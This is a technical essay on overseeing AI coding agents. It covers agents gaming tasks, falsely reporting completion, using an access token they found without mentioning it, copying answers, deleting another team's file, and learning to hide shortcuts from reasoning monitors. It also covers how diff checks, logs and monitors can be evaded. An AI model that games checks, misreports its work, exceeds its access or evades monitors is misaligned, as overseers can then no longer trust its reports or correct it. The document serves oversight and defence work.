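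Agents also kept to-do lists, and 57.8% of the items they marked complete after an edit had no check between the edit and the mark. Some of these items may have been tested later, since an agent might finish several and then test them together. Both figures also exclude checks that the developer ran outside the session.

An agent that runs tests can still be wrong when it claims success. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) used hidden tests to check the work of four coding agents on small web applications, with and without a one-page file of coding rules. With the rules file, Codex's pass rate on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

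Codex had run its own tests, and they had passed. Certain requests had to carry a unique key, so that a repeated request would not take effect twice. Codex applied this rule to parts of the application where the task hadn't asked for it, then wrote tests that expected the key. The hidden tests failed because they did not send the key.

Dhuri accepts that the wording of the rules file could support this reading. The 11 steps also came from only four applications, where later steps inherited the first mistake. The other three agents' scores hardly changed. An overseer who checked the trajectory for a test run would have found one every time, and the agent's own tests did pass, but its claim that the task was complete was false.

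Different claims therefore need different evidence:

| Claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Test output from after the last edit |
| "The task is complete" | The written task and held-out tests |
| "I changed only the parser" | The diff, plus the trajectory for actions outside the repository |
| "The reviewer approved this" | The hosting service's record of the review |
| "I used only the access I was given" | The logs of the servers that the agent contacted |

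In nine runs of Dhuri's experiment, one agent, OpenCode, used an access token it had found in the repository. Its final message did not mention this in three of those runs, but the experiment's mock server had recorded every request in a log that the agent could not change.

### Linking a session to its commit

To make any of these comparisons, the overseer has to know which sessions produced a commit. Matching them by time is unreliable because a later session may build on files from a much earlier one. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one read a file that the other had last written, with a median gap of 8.8 days between write and read. A rule that linked two sessions if one started within ten minutes of the other's end found only six of these pairs.

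*Tracybot*, a tool by Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), records the link while the agent works:

1. It saves a snapshot of the project just before and just after each set of edits by the agent. The snapshots are Git commits, but they stay out of the branch's visible history.
2. It stores the prompt that led to the edits, the planning prompts before it and the agent's responses.
3. When the developer commits, it adds a Git note that connects the commit to the snapshots. A Git note is a short text attached to a commit without changing its hash.
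4. If someone later amends or rebases the commit, it attaches a new note to the replacement.

A reviewer can then click on a line of code and read the conversation that produced it. However, Tracybot is meant to preserve the reasons behind a change, which limits its use for oversight. Before sharing the snapshots, it drops any that changed none of the committed files, and then deletes the full set from the developer's computer. This protects private experiments, but if the agent had changed `settings.py` and restored it before the commit, a snapshot containing only that edit would disappear.

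The notes are also easy to alter because they are separate from the commit, so someone with access can replace a note without changing the commit's hash. Tracybot supports only some agents, and it mainly records conversations and code changes, so it may not show that an agent downloaded an answer.

A hash chain makes later changes easier to detect. In Khan and K S's prototype, each entry in the log includes a hash calculated from the new event and the previous entry's hash:

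*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁ + *event*ₙ)

Here + joins the two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes an old event, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The prototype detected a test change of this kind and took about a third of a second to check the whole log. Someone who controls the log could still recalculate the entire chain, so the overseer should regularly save the latest hash somewhere the agent can't reach.

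Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a signed record for each commit. It would contain the commit's identifier, a hash of every session log that contributed to the commit, and the names of the models, the tools, the person responsible and any human reviewers. An overseer could then detect changes to the record or the logs, and a system that releases software could refuse any commit whose record is missing or fails verification. They describe the design but do not report results from using it.

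Each method leaves something unproved:

| Method | What it can establish | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and Git notes | Which conversation led to which lines | That nobody changed the note or left out a session |
| Hash-chained log | That nobody has changed earlier events since the overseer last saved a hash | That the log included every event in the first place |
| Signed record | That the signer linked these logs to this commit | That the logs are complete and true |

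A signature does not prevent someone from deleting the record either, which is why a missing one should block the release.

The full logs can also expose private information. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access tokens in 16 of their 45 sessions. Their hash-chained log avoids this by leaving out prompts, commands and file contents, but a monitor can't judge an agent's reasoning from what remains. An overseer can keep the full logs in a restricted store and put only their hashes in the widely shared record.

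The program that collects the logs should run outside the agent's control. Kainan and Hershman suggest a proxy, a separate program that the agent's model and tool calls have to pass through. The overseer can compare the proxy's log with the session log. If a download appears only in the proxy's log, the session log is incomplete.

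## Deciding which changes to escalate for review

The checks described above would together raise far more alarms than a maintainer could read, so an overseer has to decide which checks run first, which results stop a change, and which changes a person reviews.

### The order of the checks

Cheap, exact checks should run first, and a person's time should go to whatever they can't settle. One workable order is:

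| Stage | Examples | What happens to a flagged change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Force push, edit to a protected file, missing trailer | The program blocks it |
| Scores | Unusual co-changes, test values in the code, a monitor's suspicion score | The program logs it and passes the highest scores on |
| AI reviewer with access to the repository | Signs of gaming, unneeded edits, a false description | The change waits for a person |
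| Person | Waiting changes, sensitive files, a random sample | The person merges it, returns it or rejects it |

A rule is suitable for blocking if it is exact and a false alarm is easy to correct. The written scope for the parser task forbids edits to `settings.py`, so a program can refuse any pull request that touches the file. If the fix does need that file, the agent loses only the time it takes to ask the maintainer. Blocking is also the only useful response to actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. But a blocked agent finds out at once that its change failed and can try variations until one passes, so a person should review any session with repeated blocks.

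Most scores are too unreliable to be used for blocking changes. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would block one in 20 legitimate changes. Scores are more useful for ranking changes, ideally by the probability of a problem multiplied by the damage it could do. A change to the login code with a 5% chance of being out of scope may deserve attention before a documentation change with a 30% chance.

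The ranking model can be small and cheap, but it should be trained on the kind of evidence it will be used on. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a small model trained on session logs that included the agents' reasoning. On logs without the reasoning, its AUC was only 0.62, not far above chance. An overseer who can't see agents' reasoning should therefore train the model on logs without it.

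Logging a flag without stopping the change doesn't delay the author or add work, so it is the right setting for a new check. After a few weeks, the overseer will know how many changes the check flags and can read a sample to estimate how many flags are correct. But flagged changes still get merged, and if merging triggers a deployment, they may reach users before anyone reads the log.

Holding a change until it is reviewed prevents it from doing damage in the meantime, but also delays it. Holding suits changes that are probably fine but would do serious damage if they weren't.

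*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a similar order for its agents' actions. A sandbox (a restricted environment) limits which files the agent can edit and blocks network access. If an action would exceed those limits, a separate AI agent decides whether to allow it. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative snapshot, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the AI reviewer, which denied seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so three reached the user.

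In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as irreversible deletions, and let the rest through. It also examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. Hard-coding a date in `dates.py` happens inside the sandbox, so it would be among the 9,280 actions that the reviewer never examined. The overseer still needs checks on the diff to catch this kind of gaming.

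### Keeping rejected changes away from other agents

A rejected change can still do harm if other agents can read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents based on six frontier models could see a shared record of teammates' submissions. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most also copied one labelled as rejected. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

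The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Because so many agents in these experiments cheated even without an example to copy, the rates may be much lower in ordinary projects.

A closed pull request normally stays readable on the hosting service, where later agents can find it. The overseer should move the diff of a gamed change to a restricted store and leave only a note that a maintainer rejected the work. The agent that wrote the change still needs a reason, since OpenAI's agents found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. "Do not special-case dates" gives the agent enough information to try again without showing the trick to others.

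### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI also has an AI reviewer for finished code, which checks every pull request in its internal repositories. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that most earlier attempts gave the model only the diff and sometimes a little surrounding code. This was fast, but the model often missed how the change affected the rest of the program. Experienced engineers judged the AI reviewers' comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and further training improved it again.

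The leap-year fix shows how missing context can cause both kinds of error. The new line calls `calendar.isleap`. A reviewer that sees only this line can't tell whether the file already imports the calendar module, so it may wrongly report a missing import. It also can't tell whether another file relies on February having 28 days, so it may miss a bug there.

Each comment takes a developer's time to check, so the reviewer should make one only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. Trębacz and colleagues express this as:

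value = P(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(check) − P(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

Here *C*(saved) is the damage that a correct finding prevents, *C*(check) is the effort a person spends verifying the finding, and *C*(false alarm) is the further harm of a wrong one. The effort of checking is required whether or not the finding is correct, and it can be large. In a talk, also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled several comments that had seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed that the reviewer was right.

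OpenAI chose settings that miss some problems but raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. That is sensible for ordinary bugs, but an overseer looking for misconduct may accept more false alarms, since missing a gamed security fix could do much more harm than missing a small bug. OpenAI's reviewer accepts written instructions for each project, so the overseer can ask for a different balance on sensitive code.

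The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human pull requests. The comments on agents' code may have been less accurate, or people may have been less willing to revise code they hadn't written. A comment can also lead to a change without being correct.

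A separate test measured recall on known problems in OpenAI's own code. GPT-5.1-Codex found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall on Codex-written code fell faster when it had less time to think. An earlier AI reviewer had found these problems and people had confirmed them, so the test doesn't measure recall on problems that both had missed. The test also didn't cover deliberate gaming, only bugs.

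The reviewer and the author are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they may share blind spots, and the model could learn to write code that its own reviews don't flag. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer about as effective on agents' code as on humans' so far, but they acknowledge that they can't directly measure whether the model is avoiding its own checks. An overseer can reduce this risk by having another company's model review a sample of the changes.

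### An alert budget for 10,000 changes

An alert budget is an estimate of how many alarms a check will raise and how many of them will be correct. Suppose agents submit 10,000 changes, of which 100 (1%) are gamed and 9,900 are honest. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would raise 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false alarms.

The number of correct alarms depends on what the monitor can read. With the detection rates from Bercovich and colleagues' test of prompted cheating, 82% with reasoning and 44% from actions alone, the results are:

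| | With reasoning | Actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed changes caught | 82 | 44 |
| Gamed changes missed | 18 | 56 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Total alarms | 577 | 539 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 14% | 8% |

Even the weaker monitor is much better than chance. Of the 539 changes it flags, 44 are gamed, while 539 changes picked at random would include about five on average. The monitor is also better than an alarm for any test edit, which would be correct about 4% of the time at the same base rate.

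OpenAI's formula can show whether the alarms are worth reading. If *p* is the share that are correct, an alarm pays for itself when:

*C*(saved) > (*C*(check) + (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm)) / *p*

Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to check an alarm, and each false alarm delays the author by another 15 minutes. An alarm based on the agent's reasoning and actions is then worth checking if catching a gamed change saves more than about 3.3 hours of later work, compared with about 5.9 hours for an alarm based on actions alone. Catching a gamed fix to a payment system would easily save that much, but catching one in a throwaway script might not.

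Checking all 577 alarms at this pace would take about 144 hours. If that is too much, the overseer can raise the monitor's threshold and accept more misses. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% with reasoning, or 0.4% without it. Because a stricter threshold would also catch less gaming, the false-positive rate would have to fall even further. The overseer could also send all 577 alarms to an AI reviewer and have people read only those it flags as serious.

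### How the budget changes with the model

These results depend heavily on the assumed rate of 1%, and cheating rates differ enormously between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20.

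If agents gamed real changes at these rates, the same monitor would give the following results for 10,000 changes:

| Share gamed | False alarms | Caught, with reasoning | Caught, actions only | Correct alarms, with reasoning | Correct alarms, actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 496 | 66 | 35 | 12% | 7% |
| 4.1% | 480 | 336 | 180 | 41% | 27% |
| 8.0% | 460 | 656 | 352 | 59% | 43% |
| 50.9% | 246 | 4,174 | 2,240 | 94% | 90% |
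| 62.8% | 186 | 5,150 | 2,763 | 97% | 94% |

The bottom row has the best precision, with nearly every alarm correct, but by far the worst outcome. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions would miss more than 3,500 gamed changes. One that also sees its reasoning would flag over half of all changes, so it would hardly reduce the reviewers' work. If an agent games its changes this often, the overseer should stop using it for unsupervised work instead of trying to filter its output.

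Gray Swan built the scenarios to tempt agents into cheating, and many real tasks offer no such opportunity, so the results are not forecasts for ordinary projects. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

The tests are also small. Each model had 25 scenarios with five repeats, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Over that range, the share of alarms with reasoning that are correct would vary from 17% to 58%. The table also assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching every model, although the least frequent cheats may be the hardest to spot.

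Evidence from everyday work suggests a lower range. Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the study of real sessions described earlier, found each of two kinds of severe misconduct in about 2% of sessions. Neither kind is test gaming, so an overseer should treat 2% as a starting point and replace it with a figure from the project's own audits.

### How much people can review

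Agents can increase the number of changes much faster than a company can find reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their merged pull requests with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
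| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals with no comment.

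At 44 pull requests each, 226 developers produce about 10,000 a month. If each of them also wrote comments in three reviews, they would do 678 careful reviews, and the 577 alarms would use up roughly 85% of those. The company could ask for more careful reviews, but it would have to give people time to do them.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly over the same period. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against gradual harm to the code. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had no limits on AI spending and many new repositories.

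Human review has also declined in other AI developers' projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. By June 2026, AI-assisted pull requests received 36% as many human review comments per 1,000 lines as pull requests had in early 2024. Other pull requests received 46% as many, so AI authorship can't be the only reason for the decline.

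When people comment on agents' pull requests, they most often discuss functional correctness, followed by refactoring, documentation and style, according to a study cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026). Another study cited there found that the median pull request had no comments on specific lines.

Farrag's own study found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. In one, a reviewer said the documentation should feature a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because the program that searched for names missed many of them. Still, reviewers seem to focus mostly on the change itself. A list of files that usually change together would help them notice what is missing.

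### People review code more closely than actions

Developers who read code carefully may not watch an agent's actions any more closely than other developers do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking at it closely. Among the other users, 67% did, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

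Only 20% of respondents logged or audited agents' actions, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people review more closely. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, though it may be partly because heavy users hear about more incidents.

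Users who inspected diffs were more careful with some actions, including access to secrets and destructive commands. The survey can't show whether reading diffs made them more careful. Its figures are also self-reported by volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people finished too quickly or failed other quality checks.

A developer's approval of an action is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered it. A sandbox or an AI reviewer should handle routine requests, so that people see only a few. Those few should probably include changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, since 65% of respondents wanted the agent to stop before making such changes.

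### Estimating how many bad changes get through

The alarms show how many bad changes the overseer caught, but not how many it missed. Companies often estimate the misses from reverts and later bug fixes, but both are slow to appear. People may not notice that the gamed parser rejects 29 February 2028 until someone enters that date. Users may never complain about the longer login session, since they have no reason to object to staying logged in.

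Counting reverts also misses faults that developers repair with a new change. Reverts can make up a smaller share of pull requests even as their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised revert pull requests per developer 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the AI-written code, so they couldn't link it to the change that caused the problem.

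A quicker method is to seed known cases. The overseer inserts changes that are already known to be bad and counts how many the checks miss:

1. Make gamed and out-of-scope versions of real changes, covering each kind of misconduct that matters.
2. Submit them through the same route as ordinary agent work, without telling the reviewers which ones they are.
3. Record which stage, if any, catches each one.
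4. Use a separate control that prevents a seeded change from merging, even if everyone approves it.

If the checks catch 41 of 50 seeded changes, the estimated miss rate is 18%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 31%. The estimate applies only to the kinds of misconduct the overseer thought to include.

Seeding defects can also test people, as in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), where participants worked with an AI agent on programming tasks, some of which contained a hidden defect. In 35 of 71 attempts at tasks with a defect, participants produced evidence that could reveal it, but in five of those 35 they did not realise what the evidence meant. Rerunning the example they had been given, or asking the agent to check its own code, might not have exposed the defect.

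Making realistic seeds takes some work. Meta's HackBench, a test for monitors of AI research agents, contains 41 logs with natural cheating and 128 with cheating that researchers inserted. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the researchers also altered the later output in each log to match the inserted commands. The typical log had only one cheating command among hundreds. Claude Opus 5 was the best at finding the exact commands, with an F1 of 65%. An overseer may only need to know whether a session contains cheating, which is easier to determine.

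For UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers tested their monitor on cheating that people had already identified by hand, to estimate how much it missed. They still treat their reported cheating rates as minimums. As with OpenAI's session monitor, the cases people have noticed may be the easier ones to catch.

Random audits can find misconduct that nobody anticipated. The overseer picks changes that raised no alarm and has someone examine them thoroughly, with held-out tests and the session record. In the budget for a monitor that sees only actions, 9,461 of the 10,000 changes raise no alarm. If an audit of 1,000 of these finds six gamed changes:

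estimated misses = 9,461 × 6 / 1,000 ≈ 57

estimated miss rate = 57 / (57 + 44) ≈ 56%

The 44 are the gamed changes that the monitor caught. With only six cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 32% to 74%. An audit of only 200 changes would have about a 30% chance of finding no gaming at all, even though the monitor had missed more than half of it.

The overseer can get more from the same effort by auditing risky changes more often, for example one in five of those that touch login code and one in 50 of the rest. In estimating the total, each gamed change found in the first group then counts as five, and each one found in the second counts as 50. The estimate should also allow for gamed changes that auditors fail to recognise. If they recognise only 80% of the gamed changes planted to test them, six discoveries imply seven or eight in the sample, and the estimate of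 57 misses rises to about 71.

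## Limits of diff checks against capable agents

Better models and more data can lower a check's error rates, but some changes that game a task are identical to honest ones, and no check that uses only the diff can tell them apart. A check can also stop working once developers train agents to pass it, because an agent may learn to avoid the signs it detects while continuing the misconduct.

### Two sessions that end in the same diff

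Suppose a maintainer asks two agents to fix the leap-year bug without looking up the answer. One agent works out the rule. The other finds the fix in a later commit and copies it, as agents have done on coding benchmarks. Both submit the same line:

```python
return 29 if calendar.isleap(year) else 28
```

If an honest agent and a dishonest agent submit the same diff, a deterministic program that reads only the diff has to give both the same verdict. If it flags the change, it wrongly flags the honest agent, and if it doesn't, it misses the dishonest one. A check with some randomness, such as a language model, still flags both with the same probability. This is true however the check works, so a more capable reviewer has the same problem.

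The argument also gives a limit for large numbers of changes. Let *q* be the share of gamed changes whose diffs follow exactly the same distribution as honest ones. The check will flag these at its false-positive rate, because it cannot treat them differently from honest changes. At best, it flags all the other gamed changes. So:

TPR ≤ (1 − *q*) + *q* × FPR

If *q* is 0.4 and the false-positive rate is 5%, the true-positive rate is at most 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 62%. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, suggests setting the false-positive rate at what reviewers can afford, then reporting the true-positive rate at that setting. The highest rate any diff check could reach is:

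| Share of gaming that looks honest (*q*) | FPR of 1% | FPR of 5% | FPR of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.1% | 90.5% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 60.4% | 62% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 20.8% | 24% | 36% |

Accepting more false alarms catches very few additional gamed changes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes are gamed, and 40 of those look honest. Once the check has caught the other 60, each extra percentage point of false positives adds 99 false alarms and catches 0.4 more gamed changes, or about 248 false alarms per catch. Reading unflagged changes at random would find gamed ones at the same rate.

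Nobody has measured *q* in ordinary projects, and it must vary a great deal with the kind of misconduct:

- Every edit to a protected file appears in the diff, so *q* is zero.
- A hard-coded test date is rare in honest work, so *q* is close to zero.
- A copied one-line fix has a *q* close to one, because there are few ways to write the correct rule. A long fix copied word for word is easier to spot if the overseer has the original.
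- Deleting a database leaves nothing in the diff, so *q* is one if the rest of the work looks honest. A check with a 5% false-positive rate would flag 5% of these cases, by luck.

Very high benchmark scores don't contradict this. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that caught 99% of cheating solutions to programming problems, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It combined features of the finished files with the coding model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it writes. But the agents could only write a solution and, in some runs, edit a test file. The researchers also labelled cheating from the finished files, so *q* was close to zero. If *q* were 0.4 and the error rates on visible cheating stayed the same, a detector limited to the diff would catch 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 60%, of all cheating.

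### Why commit metadata doesn't remove the limit

Commit messages, dates, commit order and pull request descriptions can't reliably separate the two sessions, because the agent writes all of these too. An agent that copied the leap-year rule can submit the same diff and message as an agent that worked it out. Metadata can expose a careless agent, but adding more of it doesn't help against an agent that fills in every field as an honest one would.

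A proxy log, which the agent doesn't write, would show that one agent opened the later commit and the other didn't. Extra evidence of this kind can lower *q* but never raise it. If the log reduced *q* from 0.4 to 0.1, the highest possible true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate would rise from 62% to 90.5%.

The project has to collect this evidence while the agent is working. Jarmak points out that in a large organisation neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so if nothing else has recorded the evidence, the reviewer won't have it.

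### When a check becomes part of training

Developers often train coding agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass the tests and makes them more likely. Developers can also penalize attempts that a monitor flags. This makes flagged attempts rarer, but the agent can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by cheating in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses these incentives. A violation pays when its expected reward, after penalties, is higher than the reward for following the rules. For a simple version, suppose that passing earns 1 and a flag costs *P*. An honest attempt passes with probability *s*, while a gamed one always passes. The monitor flags visible gaming at rate *d*, and flags everything else at its false-positive rate *f*. The expected rewards are:

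| Kind of attempt | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Honest | *s* − *f* × *P* |
| Visibly gamed | 1 − *d* × *P* |
| Gamed, but looks honest | 1 − *f* × *P* |

With *s* = 0.6, *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, visible gaming earns less than honest work once the penalty exceeds 0.4 / 0.75, or about 0.53. Gaming that looks honest earns 0.4 more than honest work however large the penalty is, because the monitor flags both equally often. Baum concludes that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the underlying problem, and that further training can make an agent better at evading the monitor.

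*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising a coding agent for writing that it intended to cheat could lead it to keep cheating without saying so.

Google saw the same effect by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning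 its shortcuts about as often as before.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there would be 126 at the end, of which it would mention 80. The number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the model's own words would raise about 10% fewer alarms, even though cheating had grown by a quarter. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

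Other companies have exposed reasoning to the reward by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one error exposed about 8% of the reasoning in Claude Mythos's training and went unnoticed for a long time. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) OpenAI found that some of its graders had also been able to read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. It presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor them, and Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed. So letting a grader see the reasoning doesn't always lead a model to hide misconduct, and may put less pressure on the model than penalising the reasoning directly.

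### A detector that stayed accurate during training

The HackTrace experiments are the best evidence that a penalty can reduce the cheating itself. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming-contest problems with tests it could not edit. It could still cheat by hard-coding answers or adding special cases. Each attempt earned:

reward = *R* − *λ* × *ψ*

*R* is 1 if the attempt passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, *ψ* is the monitor's suspicion score from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In most of these runs, the monitor read only the model's internal states.

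Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions cheated. With a penalty (*λ* of 2 or 10), 1% to 5% did, and honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% to 27–32% of all attempts. The best-performing version of the monitor was still accurate late in training, with an AUC of at least 0.94 on the model's own passing solutions, though the lowest estimate is based on only 36 cheats.

A weak penalty (*λ* = 0.5) had no effect. A cheating attempt that the monitor flagged with full confidence still earned 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than an honest failure, and 81% of passing solutions involved cheating.

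The choice of penalty signal mattered as much as the penalty's strength. The researchers also tried a penalty from a detector that read the words in the final files, as an overseer's check on a diff might. The detector's AUC on the model's solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so by then it usually rated cheating solutions less suspicious than honest ones. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. Most of the cheats no longer had comments, and the detector scored 339 of 344 below 0.5. HackTrace's own monitor, which was not used in that run's penalty, flagged 96% of the 344 cheats.

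A third detector measured 22 features of the code and tests, including branches, comparisons and values that matched the visible tests. When the researchers used it as a penalty for 240 training steps, the cheating rate stayed at 1.2% and the detector's AUC stayed at 0.98. When they used only the seven features that measured matching values, 10.5% of passing solutions involved cheating after 120 steps. The full set of features was harder to satisfy without writing honest code.

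False alarms can also do more damage in training than in review. Another monitor asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and read the model's internal state as it answered. In one setting, honest passing solutions received an average penalty of 1.99 under this monitor, about twice the reward for passing. An honest success therefore scored lower than submitting nothing, and in longer runs the share of attempts with an empty solution file reached 90%. A version of the monitor trained on more complete labels did not cause this problem.

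These results come from one small model, short solutions and at most 360 training steps. The researchers did not test an agent that was deliberately trying to defeat the detector. A larger model working on a whole repository also has many more ways to satisfy a check. The results are therefore encouraging, but they don't establish that a diff detector would keep working throughout a frontier agent's training.

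### From written reasoning to diffs

Evidence about models' reasoning applies best to the parts of a diff that can change without affecting what the code does. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning and still submit the same code. Comments, variable names and commit messages are just as easy to change, so they should fail under pressure in much the same way. In the main HackTrace collection, where agents were told to pass "by any means necessary", 93% of the cheating solutions to problems with protected tests had a comment naming the shortcut, but an overseer shouldn't expect agents to keep leaving such comments.

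The code that produces the answer is harder to disguise. If an agent leaves the leap-year rule out of a parser, it has to add other code to accept 29 February 2024, and that code will appear in the diff. Google's run fits this, since the signs in the solutions grew while the mentions in the reasoning fell. But an agent can replace an obvious special case with a less obvious one, so this advantage will shrink as agents improve.

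Penalising an agent for its diff could also deprive the overseer of other evidence. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* used tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, and penalised the model for what it said about the cheat in its output. As the title indicates, such pressure can also change the model's private reasoning, even though the penalty applies only to the output.

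Publishing a rule creates a similar pressure without training, since agents can read a project's automated checks. The maintainer should publish the conduct that the rule requires ("do not weaken existing tests") but keep word lists and score thresholds outside the repository. The project would also benefit from one detector that never contributes to a penalty or blocks a change. The overseer can run it on a sample to see whether the other checks have stopped working. The unused monitor served this purpose in the HackTrace experiment.

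### Monitoring is becoming harder

AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts to describe how the properties that oversight depends on might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had tracked several of these properties in tests of unreleased models and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI summarises the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

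*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing down their working. They are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this when the reasoning is very long. They sometimes behave differently when monitored, and in simulated tests they have evaded monitors more often than earlier models did. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The tests of what models can leave out used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit such content in ordinary work.

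This makes the session log less dependable for overseeing coding agents, and the diff has become too limited to replace it. The Terminal Wrench results showed that a monitor catches much less gaming when it sees only the agent's actions.

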